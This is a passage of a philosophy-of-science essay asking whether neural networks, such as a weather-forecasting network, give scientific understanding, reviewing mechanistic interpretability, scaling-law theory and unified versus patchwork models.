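Crook and Kästner also argue that scientists rarely understand anything through one model alone. They draw on many models, experiments, diagrams and written explanations, each of which limits how they can interpret the others. This point fits forecasting well, since a meteorologist who looks at a network's storm forecast already knows a lot about storms and may be able to explain this one. But if that knowledge supplies the whole explanation, the network has contributed only the prediction that a storm is coming.

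### Taking networks apart as biologists do

The argument's second premise is that nobody can grasp how a trained network's results depend on its assumptions. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, reply that people can, if they study networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists divide what an organism does into simpler functions, find the parts that perform them and test the result by experiment. Kästner and Crook think this works for networks too, even though the relevant parts may be groups of units that no programmer planned.

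The main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied. They sorted the units in its first five convolutional layers into families according to what seemed to activate them, such as lines or patches of contrasting colour. Some units seemed to detect curves. They traced the connections back towards the input and found that units for simple edges fed into units for lines and slight curves, which fed into the curve detectors.

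To check whether the curve detectors were only responding to particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves. The detectors responded whatever the colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the plan, because someone who had misunderstood it would probably not have been able to build a working copy. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences.

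Knowledge of this kind can also explain surprising mistakes. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, identified an apple with a label saying "phone" stuck on it as a phone. Ordinary tests hadn't led anyone to expect this, but researchers found units in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain.

Kästner and Crook consider the objection that large models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, are too complicated for this approach. They reply that researchers don't need to examine every parameter, because the same patterns can recur many times. They also consider the worry that researchers may lack the right concepts for what they find, and answer that biologists have often had to invent new ones. Nobody fully understands the brain, but researchers have a great advantage with networks because they can record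 every activation and carry out almost any experiment.

These replies give good reasons to try, but they don't show that every network will divide into parts with describable roles. Full access to a network doesn't help much if its behaviour depends on interactions among so many parts that no short description captures them. The curve circuit is a favourable case, because it detects a simple feature early in the network. The small modular addition network is another, because researchers already understood its task.

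Kästner and Crook's reply is mainly about understanding networks. Researchers studying a weather network might find a group of units that tracks rising moist air and show that the storm forecast depends on it. They would then have a candidate explanation of the storm, but would still need evidence that the real storm formed this way. Finding the units would help with Beisbart's problem, and the evidence would deal with Sullivan's.

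### Laws for networks as wholes

People can also understand some complicated systems without tracking their parts. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. An engineer can use the law without knowing where any molecule is.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of this kind for neural networks and call it learning mechanics. It would describe training, internal representations and performance mostly through averages and other coarse statistics. They point out that researchers can inspect everything that goes into training a network, including its design, the data, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights. In their view, the difficulty is that these interact in complicated ways.

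Part of their evidence comes from simple laws that researchers have already found by experiment. Scaling laws, for instance, relate a network's error to its size or to the amount of training data. A typical one has the form

error = c × N⁻ᵃ

where N is the amount of data and c and a are constants. If a is 0.1, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.93, whatever the individual weights are. Simon and colleagues also cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and patterns that appear in many different networks.

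They call current understanding of deep learning primitive and don't claim that the theory is finished. They still want the parts to have a role in the explanation. One of their requirements is that the theory should ultimately follow from a first-principles description of how networks train, much as physicists explain Boyle's law by the motion of molecules. They also expect the theory to support mechanistic interpretability, and compare the two fields to physics and biology.

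A scaling law could help people understand networks better, but it wouldn't by itself explain the weather. The same law could hold for a network that predicts storms and one that predicts words, so it can't explain why a storm occurred. Meteorologists could use it to estimate how much more data would improve a forecast. The example of gases supports the more general point that people can understand how a result depends on a few overall quantities without tracing it through every part. A weather network would give that kind of understanding of the weather only if the quantities described the atmosphere.

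### Unified and patchwork models

Two networks can make equally good forecasts while one relies on a few general principles and the other on many separate rules. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn argues that only the first, unified network understands its subject well. By "understanding" he means the network's own internal model of the subject, not what a scientist learns from the network.

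Freeborn draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that science advances understanding by using the same few patterns of reasoning to account for many phenomena. A unified model is also shorter to describe. A list of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes many pages, but the rule for computing them fits on one line.

He expects patchworks to be the normal result of training, for three reasons. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, and most of them don't require a general rule. Training changes the weights in small steps, which tend to reach separate local solutions before a general one. And once a patchwork gives the right answers on the training data, changing it wouldn't reduce the measured error.

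The modular addition network eventually replaced memorized sums with one method. Freeborn attributes this partly to weight decay, a training technique that favours simpler solutions by penalizing large weights, and partly to the task having a simple rule to find. He contrasts this network with language models, which learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text. Researchers found that these models relied on many separate shortcuts, such as units that respond when a number falls within a certain range.

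This comparison supports his explanation but doesn't prove it, because the language models also differ from the small network in size, data and training. He gives no numerical measure of how unified a network is, and for modular addition he relies on Nanda and colleagues' existing analysis. Someone would still have to study the weather network's internal organization before applying his standard to it.

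Philosophers have also used Kitcher's account to ask whether people can explain what networks do. Freeborn reports that Prasetya thinks they can't, because tracing an output through millions of parameters gives an explanation that applies to only one network. Erasmus and Brunet reply that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation, and that researchers can use the same methods of analysis on many networks. They can, but sharing methods doesn't make any one network's forecasts follow from general principles. Beisbart's complaint about the weather network is similar to Prasetya's. The network's function applies only to the weather, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations apply to fluids in general.

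The difference between a unified model and a patchwork should matter most in unfamiliar conditions. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a 2018 network that replaced part of a climate model's calculations. The network worked well in conditions like those in its training data, but failed when the sea surface was more than 4°C warmer. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh says it failed because it didn't represent the physical processes involved. A patchwork would also fail in this way, but the failure alone doesn't show that the network was a patchwork.

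Some networks succeed because they rarely meet unfamiliar cases. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who say AlphaFold2 is accurate because scientists already had a nearly complete library of the basic protein shapes. Tomorrow's weather also usually resembles weather in the records, so even a network that had learned only a patchwork of separate patterns could forecast it well. In a much warmer climate, more weather would have no close match in those records, and forecasters would have better reason to trust a network if they knew it relied on principles that still held.
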